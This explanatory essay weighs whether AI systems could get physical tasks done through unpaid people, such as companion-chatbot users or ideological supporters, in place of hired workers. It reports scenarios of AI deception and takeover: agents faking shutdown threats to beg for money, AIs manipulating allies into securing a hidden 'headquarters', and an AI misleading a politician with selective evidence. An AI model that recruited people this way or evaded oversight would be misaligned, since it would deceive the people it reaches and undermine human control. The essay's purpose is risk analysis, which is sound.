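# Human intermediaries who act for an AI out of attachment or belief instead of payment

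## Why an AI system needs people, and the ways it can get them

A *human intermediary* is a person who carries out a physical act that an AI system has asked for, suggested or encouraged. The act can be as small as photographing a dented car. The idea matters in AI safety because most AI systems have no body, so they can affect the physical world only through people or machines that people control.

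Writers on AI risk disagree about how much an AI's need for people limits it. Some make the *cost argument*, which holds that an AI would have to hire people, and that its physical actions would stay small and isolated because hired people cost money, ask questions and leave payment records. Others reply that people also run errands for love or out of conviction, and that some users already love a chatbot. The dispute is over whether relying on such people would avoid the limits that come with hiring.

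### What software still cannot do by itself

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or an email account, that let it carry out tasks in many steps. The range of tasks agents can do without help has grown quickly. In June 2025, four agents in the AI Village, a public experiment that gives models their own computers and a long-term goal, were trying to book a library for an event. They couldn't phone the library, had no money, and struggled with the image puzzles that websites use to block bots, according to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*. By January 2026, an agent named Henry had acquired a phone number overnight, connected itself to a voice system and called its owner, an app developer, to ask for more work, according to Bhatt's *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World*. The article also mentions an agent that reportedly called more than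 80 restaurants to ask about ingredients. Making payments is even easier for an agent once a user provides card details.

AI systems can largely write, call and pay on their own, but they still mostly need people to see, carry and touch things. An insurer's AI agent can open a claim after a car accident, but someone has to photograph the car. A medical agent can book a brain scan, but the patient still has to go in for it. Bhatt calls a person in this role a "Human API", after the interfaces that programs use to call on one another.

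Robots are the obvious alternative to people, and they are improving fast. Manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, but over 60% went to entertainment, data production or research, and only 5% to warehouses and logistics (Counterpoint Research, *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026*, 2026). The company Figure tested a humanoid in 30 homes it had never seen, where it had to make beds, fold towels and tidy living rooms. It finished 56% of the chores, far more than the 9% managed by a similar model without the same pretraining, but still left nearly half unfinished (Gulf News, *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*). Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* notes that doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years, and that working in a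 dusty factory or on a street is harder still.

The need for people will probably shrink as robots get cheaper and more reliable, but more slowly than robots improve. Robots have owners, so to use one, an AI system would need the owner's permission or a way to take control of it, whereas a person can simply agree to help.

### Four ways to get a parcel across town

An AI system might need a person for a harmless errand, such as carrying a parcel from a locker at a railway station to an office on the other side of the city. There are four ways to get someone to do it.

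- Payment. The system posts the job, names a price and sends the money when a photograph shows the parcel on the right desk. Someone who acts for pay is a *hired intermediary*. Marketplaces for this exist: RentAHuman, a site where AI agents can hire people, offers to send someone to collect a package.
- Attachment. A woman has talked every evening for eight months to a *companion chatbot*, meaning a chatbot built or used for an ongoing personal relationship. The chatbot tells her that the parcel matters to it and asks if she could pick it up on her way to work. If she goes out of love, friendship or loyalty towards the chatbot, she is an *attached intermediary*.
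- Belief. The system finds a volunteer who thinks that the parcel serves a cause. It might hold leaflets for a campaign the volunteer supports, or the cause might be the AI itself, if the volunteer is convinced that AI systems deserve help or ought to be in charge. This is a *committed intermediary*.
- Deception about the task. The system tells a courier that the parcel is a birthday present when it is really a replacement part for a computer.

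Attached and committed intermediaries are both *persuaded intermediaries*, as opposed to hired ones.

Deception changes what people think they are doing, but unlike pay, attachment or belief, it doesn't give them a reason to do it. A courier who thinks the package is a birthday present still wants a fee or is doing a friend a favour. Deception therefore combines with any of these motives, and often with pay, since employers don't usually tell couriers the reason for a delivery. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes how an agent could break a criminal plan into errands that are each legal and dull, and give each one to a different person. In English law, a person used this way is an *innocent agent*. Krook's example is Saunders, who gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate a little and passed the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders, not his wife, of the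 murder.

Real errands tend to be mixed or hard to classify. In February 2026 an advertisement on RentAHuman asked for someone to hand a cold Pepsi to "my human David" at a club door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) describe what seems to be the same posting in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*. Although it looks like plain hiring by a machine, they could not rule out that a person was directing the account. They also point out that workers on the site see the task but never its purpose.

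Bhatt imagines a stranger mixture, in which an agent needs its user's social security number while the user is busy in a meeting. The agent has learned from old messages that the user's mother knows the number and answers her phone, so it calls her. If she helps, she does it out of love for her child. She feels nothing for the software, so she is not an attached intermediary. But an agent with access to someone's contacts can get help from people because they are loyal to that person.

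One volunteer who helped the agents in the AI Village doesn't fit neatly into any of the categories. The agents needed someone to host a public reading of a story they had written, in a San Francisco park, and one of them asked on Twitter. Larissa Schiavo, who works with a group that studies whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration, offered to do it for free. In *PRIMARY HOPE*, Schiavo says she did it mostly out of curiosity. She also had a hunch that it would be useful to have precedents of people helping AI agents in good faith when little was at stake. That partly principled motive makes her closer to a committed intermediary than to an attached one, though "committed" is a strong word for hosting a single evening event. Afterwards she offered $100 for supplies for a second event.

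### Whose plan, and whose aim

Discussions of AI and human helpers often fail to distinguish three situations, which differ in who had the idea and whose purpose the act serves. The parcel example can show the differences.

Suppose first that a man has already decided to deliver it. He tells his chatbot, which calls this a wonderful idea. Nobody recruited him, because the plan was already his and the chatbot only approved of it. Approval can still do harm when the plan is a bad one, and a court might well convict a human for giving it. Krook cites an English appeal ruling under which saying "oh goody" to someone who announces a murder would be enough encouragement.

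In the next situation, the chatbot brings up the parcel. Perhaps it and the user have spent weeks inside a spy story, and a secret delivery is a likely next line. A language model produces text that fits the conversation so far, so it can propose a mission without having a goal that the mission serves. If the user stays at home, the story goes another way. This situation also includes agents that work for a user. The insurer's agent that requests photographs of a car is proposing a physical task, but the aim is the insurer's. The same is true when a person, whom Krook calls the criminal user, directs an agent to organise a robbery and lets it find the drivers. To the drivers, this might look exactly like an AI running its own operation, but a person is committing the crime and using the software as a go-between.

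In the last situation, the AI system needs the parcel moved for a goal of its own and looks for someone to move it. A goal of its own here means a result that the system works towards over many steps and that no user or operator asked for. The system need not have feelings or consciousness. Krook imagines an agent told to "make me lots of money" that sets up an illegal pyramid scheme while its user is away. It hires people to found the company and arrange the meetings, and it writes a small religion to inspire the members, who would then be committed intermediaries.

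The dispute concerns only this last situation. The cost argument is about how far an AI with its own aims could act in the physical world, and a chatbot that praises a user's plan has no such aims to advance. Recorded cases therefore need sorting before they count as evidence for either side. This includes even the best documented ones, such as the 2021 intrusion at Windsor Castle by a man whose chatbot had praised his plan to kill the Queen, and the 2025 Miami case.

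Two kinds of evidence help sort these cases. The first is the system's instructions, which show whether a human set the goal. The second is how the system responded to a refusal, or would have responded to one. A chatbot in a role-play drops the request or changes the plot, whereas a system with a goal that depends on moving the parcel will try another person. Both kinds of evidence are hard to obtain because companies and users keep most conversations private.

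The reading in the park was harmless, but it comes closer to the last situation than most cases do. The agents chose the goal themselves and kept looking for help when a venue didn't answer. But they chose it because AI Digest had told them to choose something. When they settled on writing a story, the staff remarked that this was a little underwhelming, and the agents added a suggestion from Twitter to gather 100 people to celebrate it. Staff later told them to give up on venues and pick a park, and also found the person who filmed the event. Twenty-three people came. A later project clearly belongs with the cases where agents work toward someone else's goal, because AI Digest gave the models the task of getting a park cleaned. They collected 13 volunteer sign-ups. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* reports that one volunteer cleaned a park in Philadelphia unpaid. A Claude model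 wrote that summary, which carries a warning about possible errors.

A system's statements about its motives are weak evidence of what those motives are. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports on AI agents that begged for $20, said they would be shut down without it, and in some cases posed as children. These pleas appear to show an AI using sympathy and deception to recruit helpers for its own survival, but a person who wanted many $20 payments could have written the same thing.

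### What makes attachment possible

Few people would run an errand for a search engine, but current chatbots have several features that make it easier to form a personal bond with them. Developers added most of these features to make the product more useful.

Memory across conversations is probably the most important feature for building attachment. Older chatbots started afresh each time, while current ones can remember a user's preferences, medical history and work, so the user doesn't have to repeat them. The owner of an agent called Henry told it about his goals, his business and his personal relationships. People expect a friend to ask how yesterday's hospital appointment went, and a chatbot with memory can do the same. Voice adds to the attachment, since a spoken conversation feels less like using a program.

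A stable persona gives the user someone in particular to be attached to. Schiavo tries hard not to treat AI systems as people, but after a few emails and one evening she had definite feelings about the models. She found OpenAI's o3 bossy, and it claimed to have a phone and to be named Olivia Zhao. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet seemed like a good teammate, and she noticed herself warming to Claude in general, though she admits this was based on "vibes".

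A commercial chatbot is also always available. It answers within seconds at any hour and will stay on the same subject for as long as the user likes. The Village agents, by contrast, ran for only about two hours a day, and Schiavo sent three emails before realising that they were offline. Some people are also drawn to a chatbot because it isn't human. Newsday quotes Banks, a Syracuse University professor, as observing that lots of people don't get along with other people.

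The last feature is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user. It comes partly from training on human ratings, because people tend to rate agreement highly. In a long exchange, it can help produce a *delusional spiral*, in which user and chatbot reinforce a false belief. Flattery can work even when it is unintended. The agents' notes listed Schiavo as their "PRIMARY HOPE" for a host, and she writes that the phrase flattered her ego, although she thought this was probably not the intent.

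Estimates of how many people have such a bond depend heavily on the question asked. In February 2026, 4% of US adults (roughly ten million people) said they ever use chatbots for companionship, and 10% for emotional support or advice, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Among adults under 30, one in five say they get emotional support from a chatbot, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

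*The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) reports a much larger figure than Pew's. Its May 2026 survey found that 27% of US adults who are online use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Most of the gap is due to the range of uses it counts, from romantic chat and company when lonely to role-play and amusement. Of that 27%, 31% said they consider their chatbot a friend, and another 15% said the relationship was more complicated than that. The 31% comes to about 8% of online adults, twice Pew's figure for companionship, perhaps because people can think of a chatbot as a friend without going to it for company. Both figures indicate the size of the group from which attached intermediaries would most likely come, not the number of people who would run an errand for a chatbot.

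## The case that the need to hire people keeps physical action small

Writers tend to make the cost argument in pieces, often while answering a scenario in which an AI takes over the world. Put together in its strongest form, it runs like this:

1. An AI system without a body needs people to carry out physical acts.
2. It has to find those people, pay them and check their work.
3. People ask what a task is for. Some refuse it, and some report it.
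4. Payments leave records, and banks and governments can trace the money and freeze it.
5. Every extra person is another chance for somebody to discover the operation.
6. An AI system can therefore get small, isolated things done through people, but can't build them up into anything large.

This argument depends on money in only two ways, despite its name. The AI has to pay people, and the payments can be traced or frozen. An AI whose helpers all worked for free would still need people, have to find and supervise them, and face questions and the risk of discovery, though perhaps fewer questions and less risk.

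### Why physical work still needs people

Hardly anyone disputes that people are needed today, even those who expect the need to end soon. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, expects fast automation, but she writes in her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that removing every person from any major sector would still cut its output to zero. If nobody could do farm work, the tractors and harvesters would sit idle and everyone would starve, as people would have a thousand years ago.

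The disagreement is about how long AI will need people for physical work. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, debate when AI systems could maintain themselves and keep growing in number if every human died. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not be possible within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median guess is fifty years. He expects machines to take over 95 to 99% of many jobs while a person does the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot bolted to the factory floor. The remaining tasks are also scattered around the world, so if a product needs something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine.

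How long the cost argument can hold therefore depends partly on which of them is right.

### What hiring adds

An AI that hires people needs money, and James Fodor argues in a 2022 critique of AI takeover scenarios that governments could freeze such an AI's assets and block its transfers. If it avoided this by controlling its own territory, he argues, it would face blockades and sanctions. Fodor compares such an AI to Vladimir Putin, who runs a large state and still has great trouble imposing his will on his neighbours.

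Payment also creates a trail. An AI system has no legal identity, so any bank account it uses belongs to a person or a company. The owner might notice the spending, and investigators can question the owner. The worker also has a record of the payment, which links the worker to the account even if the worker never knew who the employer was.

The trail left by hiring people is a more serious limit on an AI than the price. One reader of Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, objected that people can already earn money in remote jobs and use it to hire others in cities they will never visit. An AI could do the same. The reader added that a ban on AI systems spending money would face extreme economic pressure, which seems right, since an agent that can't buy anything is much less useful to its owner. A lack of money would slow an AI at first, but a capable one might soon earn enough to hire people.

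### Questions and suspicion

Lee's own case barely depends on money. Replying to that reader, he takes up Holden Karnofsky's claim, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on Cold Takes, that AIs without bodies could build enough military technology to overpower civilisation. Lee supposes the AI has a trillion dollars and virtual labour equal to a million workers, and asks what it would do next.

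The AI couldn't simply build a robot factory. Almost everywhere in the developed world, a large factory needs a permit, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory was for. The skilled workers would work out what they were making, and some would tell the government. A remote Pacific island has fewer officials, but the AI would first have to build ports and airports there, which might take years, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops around the world would be harder to spot. Lee thinks they could make a lot of small arms, but not the heavy equipment needed to win a global war. He admits that a superintelligent AI might think of something he can't.

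In this example, both the workers inside the project and outsiders, such as planning officers and people who track shipping, ask questions. Loyal workers would pose less risk to the AI, but their loyalty wouldn't get it a building permit or hide a new port.

Lee expects suspicion to work against smaller requests too. In what appears to be his reply to another reader of Understanding AI, he considers an AI that tries to collect a company's unwritten knowledge by asking its staff. If several employees start getting oddly specific questions from a stranger, he argues, the company will realise something is wrong and tell everyone to stop answering. The reader doubted this, asking whether large organisations are really so good at resisting phishing, fraudulent emails made to look genuine. They don't reliably resist it, but phishing usually takes only one person's mistake, whereas a long project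 would fail unless many people stayed unsuspicious for months.

Another objection is that an AI might not have to recruit anyone. Another of Lee's readers imagined a rogue AI inside an Amazon warehouse, where the staff already pick and pack whatever the system tells them to. The AI could send products wherever it liked without the workers noticing anything odd. Amazon hires and pays these workers, so the AI would avoid both the wages and the awkward questions. Lee found the example interesting and asked how one gets from there to taking over the world. That is a fair reply about world conquest, but in making it Lee concedes that an AI could get a good deal of physical work done this way.

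### How the risk grows with the number of people

The cost argument depends heavily on how many people an operation involves, because each of them might report it. Suppose each person has the same chance *p* of reporting the operation and decides independently. The chance that none of *n* people reports it is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, the chance of staying secret is 90% with ten people, 37% with a hundred, and about 1 in 23,000 with a thousand.

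The result depends heavily on *p*. If *p* is 0.01% instead, a plan involving a thousand people still has a 90% chance of staying secret. An AI could lower *p* by splitting a plan into errands that each look routine, as in Krook's criminal schemes, so that the people doing them see nothing suspicious to report. But people don't decide independently. They talk to each other, and one worried colleague can alert a whole building. Splitting also suits some tasks better than others. A courier can carry one part without knowing what it is for, but the people who assemble a large machine can see what they are building.

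How many people an AI would need depends on what it is trying to do. The largest figures come from the debate about self-sufficiency, where Cotra asks Lee to imagine a population of AIs that depends on a thousand unskilled people, who wear head cameras and take directions from the AIs through earpieces. Lee agrees that an AI could run a society this way at least a decade before robots could do everything, if it had willing people. But he thinks it would take tens of millions of them, because the work is so varied and spread out, and he doubts that they would put up with it and hopes that they wouldn't.

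Tens of millions is an estimate of how many people it takes to keep a whole industrial civilisation running for the benefit of AIs. We can infer very little from it about how many an AI would need for a burglary or an act of sabotage, or even to keep one hidden data centre going. Cotra guesses that today's AI population also depends on tens of millions of people, but she expects the number to shrink and thinks researchers should track it. Once it falls to thousands or hundreds, she argues, a small group of coerced people or "willing defectors" becomes very important. Lee doesn't think thousands would be enough. Still, both treat the workforce's size and willingness as the things to watch, and neither says much about what the workers would earn.

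An AI with only a few helpers might also still have large effects. Fodor was responding partly to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who describes a superintelligent AI that orders proteins by email and gets one unsuspecting person to mix them, starting a microscopic factory. If something like that could work, limiting an AI to one helper would give no protection. Fodor argues that new technology takes years of testing, specialised equipment and hands-on experience. The F-35 fighter, his example, took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production. He says people hired online couldn't build a nanofactory in a few months, however clever the AI in charge. The cost argument needs this claim about technology, or a similar one, because having few helpers only limits the damage if a few helpers can't do very much.

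### Capability and power

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, presents the most general version of the idea that an AI's surroundings limit it. The paper, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to modify its environment. A system could be excellent at planning and still have no way to move an object.

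Narayanan and Kapoor describe the path to disaster as two steps. Growing capability gives AI systems more power, and enough power leads to humans losing control. They would rather block the first step, whereas those who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can stop a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, and so concentrate on making sure that powerful systems have harmless aims. Narayanan and Kapoor want organisations to give AI systems only the access a job requires, monitor the systems, and install automatic cut-offs. They also count on existing rules, from financial controls to safety regulation. To prevent biological attacks, for instance, they would screen people who try to buy the materials.

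Most of these controls apply whether or not the person is paid. A volunteer who orders a dangerous substance has to pass the same screening as a hired courier. But the controls mostly cover consequential acts, and many physical acts are too minor to trigger any. Someone who photographs a building because a chatbot asked them to doesn't have to buy anything or get a licence or anybody's approval. This fits the cost argument's conclusion that physical action stays small quite well, since the acts that escape the controls are small ones.

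In September 2025 the two authors restated their thesis in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They write that many of the limits on an AI's power are, and should be, external to it, so that it can't remove them by improving its own design. They say their view is as much a prescription as a prediction.

Whether human intermediaries limit an AI system depends on how well it can persuade them. A person who refuses an errand can change their mind after a conversation, and these systems are good at conversation. This makes people different from external limits such as a lack of hands or a refused permit, which better software can't remove.

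### Whether an AI could win followers

Fodor's 2022 argument also covers people who act out of loyalty instead of for pay. He notes that Napoleon, Genghis Khan and Hitler raised their armies more by inspiring loyalty than by bribing or threatening people, and that they inspired it through their presence, speeches and record of success. Fodor finds it much less clear how an AI that communicates by text or video could do the same. It might use a human front man, but then it would depend on that person to keep everyone else loyal, which he considers highly dangerous for the AI.

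A figurehead can rebel and end the arrangement, but many people in history have ruled for years through a loyal one. How safe this is for an AI depends on how strongly that one person is attached to the AI.

Fodor also doubted that an AI would have the skills to manage people, because humans learn these skills over years of dealing with each other and he saw no obvious way to teach them to a machine. Current chatbots have weakened this part of his case. Their sycophancy falls well short of the skill needed to run an organisation, but it shows that ordinary training can produce social skills.

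The exchanges on Understanding AI include a similar argument, again apparently from Lee. People are easiest to persuade when they trust the speaker and feel connected to them, and talking face to face works better than a phone call, which works better than text. An AI begins with no friends and can't meet anyone in person, so it would be at a huge disadvantage. The point about trust is sensible, and it probably applies to an AI that contacts strangers. It applies much less to a companion chatbot whose user has confided in it every night for months, because that user already trusts it.

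Narayanan and Kapoor predict, more precisely, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They stress self-interest because subjects in many tests of AI persuasion have little or nothing to lose. In one set of tests, some subjects only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others stood to give up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do voluntarily. Such results are weak evidence about whether an AI could talk someone into a dangerous act.

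The criticism of the tests is a good one, but the prediction offers less protection than it seems to. Trained humans already talk people into joining cults and handing over their savings, so an AI that merely equalled them could recruit some helpers. A chatbot can also talk to a huge number of people at once, while a human recruiter can work on only a few. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it isn't clear how much allowance to make for the limited patience of human persuaders, which matters here because a companion chatbot's advantage may lie mostly in patience. And many errands aren't against the helper's interest, so someone who loves a chatbot might be glad to run one.

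The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of the *AI 2027* forecast, disputed the prediction, arguing that evolution had no reason to bring human abilities near their maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability comes from tools and training more than from biology, so better AI will improve human performance too. That may well hold for a team of professional forecasters, but it is less reassuring about a lonely user, who has no team and isn't competing with the chatbot. In their restatement, Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that AI companions, and the harms of sycophancy that people call "AI psychosis", surprised most observers.

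### What is left if nobody has to be paid

Fodor's main claim is that an AI can't inspire loyalty and so would have to rely on bribes and threats. Evidence that people act for chatbots out of love or belief therefore counts against him more directly than any change in the price of labour. His secondary point, about frozen assets, would not apply to unpaid helpers. Even if he is wrong about loyalty, his argument about slow technology would not be affected, because devoted volunteers would need laboratories and years of testing as much as employees would.

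Unpaid helpers would barely weaken Lee's argument on money, since he already grants the AI a trillion dollars. They would weaken it more on scrutiny. His robot factory fails partly because workers get suspicious and report it, and workers who believed in the project might keep quiet, though the permits, the deliveries and the size of the project would still give it away. His argument is therefore strong against an AI that wants an army but much weaker against one that wants a few dozen discreet helpers. Lee also doubts that people would put up with taking an AI's orders, but that doubt is about willingness, not pay, and he offers it as a hunch.

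Narayanan and Kapoor treat financial controls as one safeguard among many, so unpaid help would remove only that one. The others are strongest where an act needs a permit, a purchase or access to a guarded system. For everything else, the limit is the judgement of the person the AI asks.

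## The case that attached or committed people remove that limit

People on the other side think a person's judgement is a weak safeguard if they love the AI or share its cause. The woman who has talked to a companion chatbot every evening for eight months wouldn't want a fee for moving a parcel for it, so a bank would have no payment to trace. She would trust the request, so she would be less likely to ask what is inside. If a colleague got curious, she might keep quiet to protect the chatbot or her own privacy. And if the office closed early that day, she might go at lunchtime, whereas a courier would mark the delivery as failed.

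The opposing view holds that wages, questions and records, which the cost argument treats as separate obstacles, all come from hiring strangers. On this view, an AI that could find people with a different motive would avoid all three. Few people who hold this view have argued for every part of it, and some of their examples involve pay.

### Allies who own the building

In Holden Karnofsky's 2022 post on Cold Takes, human allies help AIs mainly by owning things for them. He assumes AI systems that are no cleverer than people but extremely numerous. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level system could also run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. People could still switch off the servers, so the AIs need an "AI headquarters", a property where they can safely run servers and factories. Human allies could rent or buy one for them. Because the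 property would officially belong to a person, the authorities might find the headquarters very hard to detect.

In Karnofsky's scenario, the ally owns the AI's bank account, already knows about the spending and approves of it. This answers one part of the cost argument, the risk that the account's owner notices the spending.

Karnofsky suggests that AIs could win allies through manipulation, deception, threats, or honest promises of better treatment once the AIs are in charge. The AIs could also give allies valuable inventions and instructions for making money. Much of this is closer to hiring than to love or belief, because the ally works for a reward, either money now or better treatment after the takeover. Someone who acts under threat has a strong reason to look for a way out. Manipulation is the method most likely to produce a persuaded intermediary, but Karnofsky doesn't describe how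 it would work.

Karnofsky also thinks a few allies could be enough to start with. He describes a scenario, whose details he calls speculative, in which humans keep human-level AI to a tiny share of the world's computers, but one AI copies itself onto hacked servers, recruits a few people, and has them rent more machines with the money it earns. To outsiders, this might look like a small group trading on the financial markets. Renting servers takes little more than a signature and a credit card, so this stage needs far fewer people than the tens of millions Lee thinks running a society for AIs would take. But later stages of the scenario involve factories and military equipment, where Lee's objections about permits and suspicious workers apply again.

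Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, addresses the question mostly in a footnote to *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He writes there that AIs can "manipulate (or simply pay)" large numbers of people to do what they want in the physical world. In the main text he adds that people already do many things on behalf of others they have never met. The word "simply" suggests that he considers paying people the easier option. If he is right, the cost argument fails even for hired people, and an AI wouldn't need helpers who are attached to it.

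### Working through ambitious people

The post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* grew out of an argument between its author and a friend, who believed in something like an efficient market for power. The friend argued that society pushes back because people notice new tricks and adapt to them, whereas a computer can be hacked suddenly. The author replied that Hitler, Lenin and Napoleon had each taken over a country, so a superintelligent AI could help someone do the same. It could also back many ambitious people and put more effort into those who made progress. The author expects such an AI to find quicker routes to power, and uses the historical examples only to show that at least one route exists.

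Fodor also mentioned Napoleon and Hitler as people who inspired a loyalty he doubted an AI could match. In the post's scenario, the AI doesn't have to match it, because the human proxy inspires the loyalty.

One objection is that these men were lucky to live in unstable times. The author accepts that luck played a part, but notes that Lenin failed for years before the war gave him an opening, and an AI could wait too. Hitler and Lenin also wrote about their plans years before carrying them out, which suggests that they didn't just benefit from events. These are reasonable points, though the author admits that most people with such ambitions fail. Backing several of them at once would improve the AI's odds, but more people would then know about the plan.

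The scenario's bigger weakness is that a proxy who succeeds needs the AI less than he did before, because as dictator he has an army and a secret police. Fodor thought a human front man would be highly dangerous for an AI, and backing several only helps until one of them wins. The post argues that AI surveillance would help future dictators control their subordinates, but that wouldn't help the AI control the dictator. A man who accepts an AI's help because he wants to rule a country is also neither attached nor committed, since he is acting to gain power for himself.

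The post comes closer to describing persuaded intermediaries when it discusses "AI psychosis". Its author argues that some people already act in the interest of a chatbot persona, and that some of them wreck their lives for no gain except a feeling of being historically important or intellectually special. The author concludes that a superintelligent AI could easily summon "vast hordes" of helpers, even without money. That is a big step, since a person who gives up a job and a marriage over a chatbot has shown that it can influence them, but not that they would be useful for carrying out tasks. The author concedes that the people affected so far are probably more mentally ill than average, and expects smarter models to influence a wider range of people.

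The same post suggests that an AI could win over the head of an AI company, which would not require hordes of people. The author thinks company heads would be easier to persuade than most people, because they already expect AI to turn out well and are biased towards things they helped to create. Their companies' models write code that runs almost everywhere and talk to almost a billion people. This may be the hardest case for the cost argument, because one attached person at the top could give orders to thousands of employees whose wages come out of the normal payroll. The payments would leave records, but they would not look unusual. The employees could still ask questions, and some of them would understand the technology very well.

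### A likeable AI with a few talented friends

A commenter under *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes a more modest scenario, in which several talented people become attached to an AI that is likeable but not especially clever. They might charm a politician who normally avoids computers, improve the AI's capabilities, or discredit people who want to act against it. The commenter thinks that five slightly above-average people with different skills, who trusted each other through the AI, would be formidable. For instance, getting attention on social media takes both the technical skill to understand the ranking algorithm and the social skill to exploit it, and few people have both.

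The AI in this story doesn't plan much. The commenter calls it a Schelling point, a game theory term for a choice that people converge on without having agreed to, and suggests that it may not even need to encourage its friends. It might have no goal of its own if its friends decided for themselves that it should have more influence, or that nobody should be allowed to shut it down. This makes the distinction between an AI that recruits people and a chatbot that merely talks to them less useful than it seems, because people could carry out plans for a system's benefit even if it had no plan and never asked them for anything.

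The commenter then raises a serious doubt about whether the most useful helpers would become attached. These would be security experts, engineers and perhaps criminals, who tend to be young and male, and such people seem surprisingly resistant to falling for a chatbot. Of the people the commenter has seen declare love for Claude or for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, most were older and about four in five were women. Chatbots' default writing style may put young men off, or people interested in how the models work may find them less mysterious.

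This is one person's impression of people who post about their feelings, and an engineer in love with a chatbot might keep quiet about it for professional reasons. Surveys of who becomes attached are better evidence. But if the impression is right, it matters mostly for tasks that need rare skills. Anyone can carry a parcel, and a nurse or an office cleaner can get into places that a security expert can't.

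### Trust that comes from being right

An AI might avoid questions even from people who feel no affection for it. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a post from early 2026, predicts that people will trust AI systems because doing so usually works out well. It argues that picturing AI persuasion as a sales pitch is a mistake.

The post's example is a politician whose AI says that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. The AI has been right before, including about an infrastructure bill, where ignoring its warning led to $40 million in emergency repairs for the state. Colleagues now seem to have noticed problems with the adviser too, and a think tank has published critical graphs, but all of this traces back to the same AI. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, the AI picks the weakest counterarguments it can find.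 The politician never really tries to spot the lie, because it looks like the AI's other surprising advice, which was correct. Anyone who insisted on checking everything would work more slowly and might lose out to rivals who didn't.

The author expects such an AI to persuade most people of something slightly crazy, but not that 1 + 1 = 3. The AI in the example is far more capable than a companion chatbot and has the goal of misleading people.

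If this account is right, it supports the claim that people will stop questioning an AI's requests, but it also suggests that love and belief aren't required. The politician isn't devoted to the AI and doesn't share a cause with it. A hired assistant who had followed an AI's instructions for a year without trouble might stop asking questions for the same reason.

### Why a shared purpose can replace pay

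Economists have studied the part of the argument about money. *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models an employer who hires a worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. The employer can see the result but not how hard the worker tried. An AI without a body is in a similar position, since it can ask for a photograph of the parcel on the right desk but usually can't watch the journey.

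The worker chooses an amount of effort *e*, which is also the probability that the project succeeds. Effort costs the worker *e*²/2. Success is worth *π* to the employer. The worker gets a fixed wage whatever happens, a bonus *b* if the project succeeds, and a personal satisfaction *θ* from the success itself. For someone who works only for money, *θ* is zero. The worker's best choice of effort is

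*e* = *b* + *θ*

and if the worker has no attractive alternative, the employer's best choice of bonus is

*b* = max{0, (*π* − *θ*)/2}.

The bonus and the satisfaction affect effort in exactly the same way, so an employer can replace one with the other. Suppose success is worth 0.4 to the employer. A worker who cares only about money gets a bonus of 0.2 and succeeds 20% of the time. A worker with a *θ* of 0.2 gets a bonus of 0.1 and succeeds 30% of the time. A worker who cares about success as much as the employer does gets no bonus and succeeds 40% of the time. Besley and Ghatak cite studies that found for-profit hospitals rely more on bonuses for their managers than non-profit hospitals do.

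The satisfaction can come from the kind of work, the way the organisation does it, or who the employer is. The model can therefore apply to both a woman who runs an errand for a chatbot's sake and a volunteer who believes in a campaign.

It doesn't show that motivated people work for nothing. The bonus can disappear, but the fixed wage stays at whatever the worker needs to live on. That makes little difference for a parcel, because the woman has a job and was going that way anyway, but somebody who worked for an AI full time would still need money to live on. A worker with good alternatives costs more, although the employer gets a discount equal to *θ*.

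The savings depend most on a good match between worker and mission. A worker who cares about a different mission gets less satisfaction from success, so the employer has to offer a larger bonus and still gets less effort. Besley and Ghatak assume that everyone can see what everyone else cares about, which makes good matches easy to find. An AI would have to work this out from what people tell it. A companion chatbot that a user has confided in for months may know more about that user than most employers know about their staff, but people also confide things they would never act on.

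Besley and Ghatak also take motivation as given. Their model shows what an employer saves by finding people who already care, but not whether a chatbot could make them care. It also doesn't cover secrecy, because the worker decides only how hard to try, not whether to call the police. The model therefore supports the claim about pay and, to some extent, the claim about initiative, since a motivated worker tries hard when nobody is watching. The claims about trust and silence need other evidence.

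### How attachment differs from belief

One classification divides an AI's possible supporters into "rationalists", who agree with its goal, and "believers", who care about the AI itself. Despite their name, the believers are attached intermediaries, while the rationalists are committed ones. Suppose an AI whose job is to make paperclips decides that it could make more of them if it controlled the world's nuclear weapons. Rationalists would support it because they want the paperclips, or because they think that one owner of all the weapons would bring world peace. Believers would support it because it is their friend, even if they would prefer that it made something else.

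The difference affects what an AI could ask for. Rationalists can compare each request with the goal, and may refuse one that doesn't seem to serve it. Besley and Ghatak similarly argue that a donor who pushes a charity to change its mission risks demotivating its staff. An AI that had recruited animal-rights campaigners to deliver leaflets would struggle to get them to guard a data centre unless it convinced them that this helped animals. Somebody who loves the AI might do either job, as long as the AI seemed to want it.

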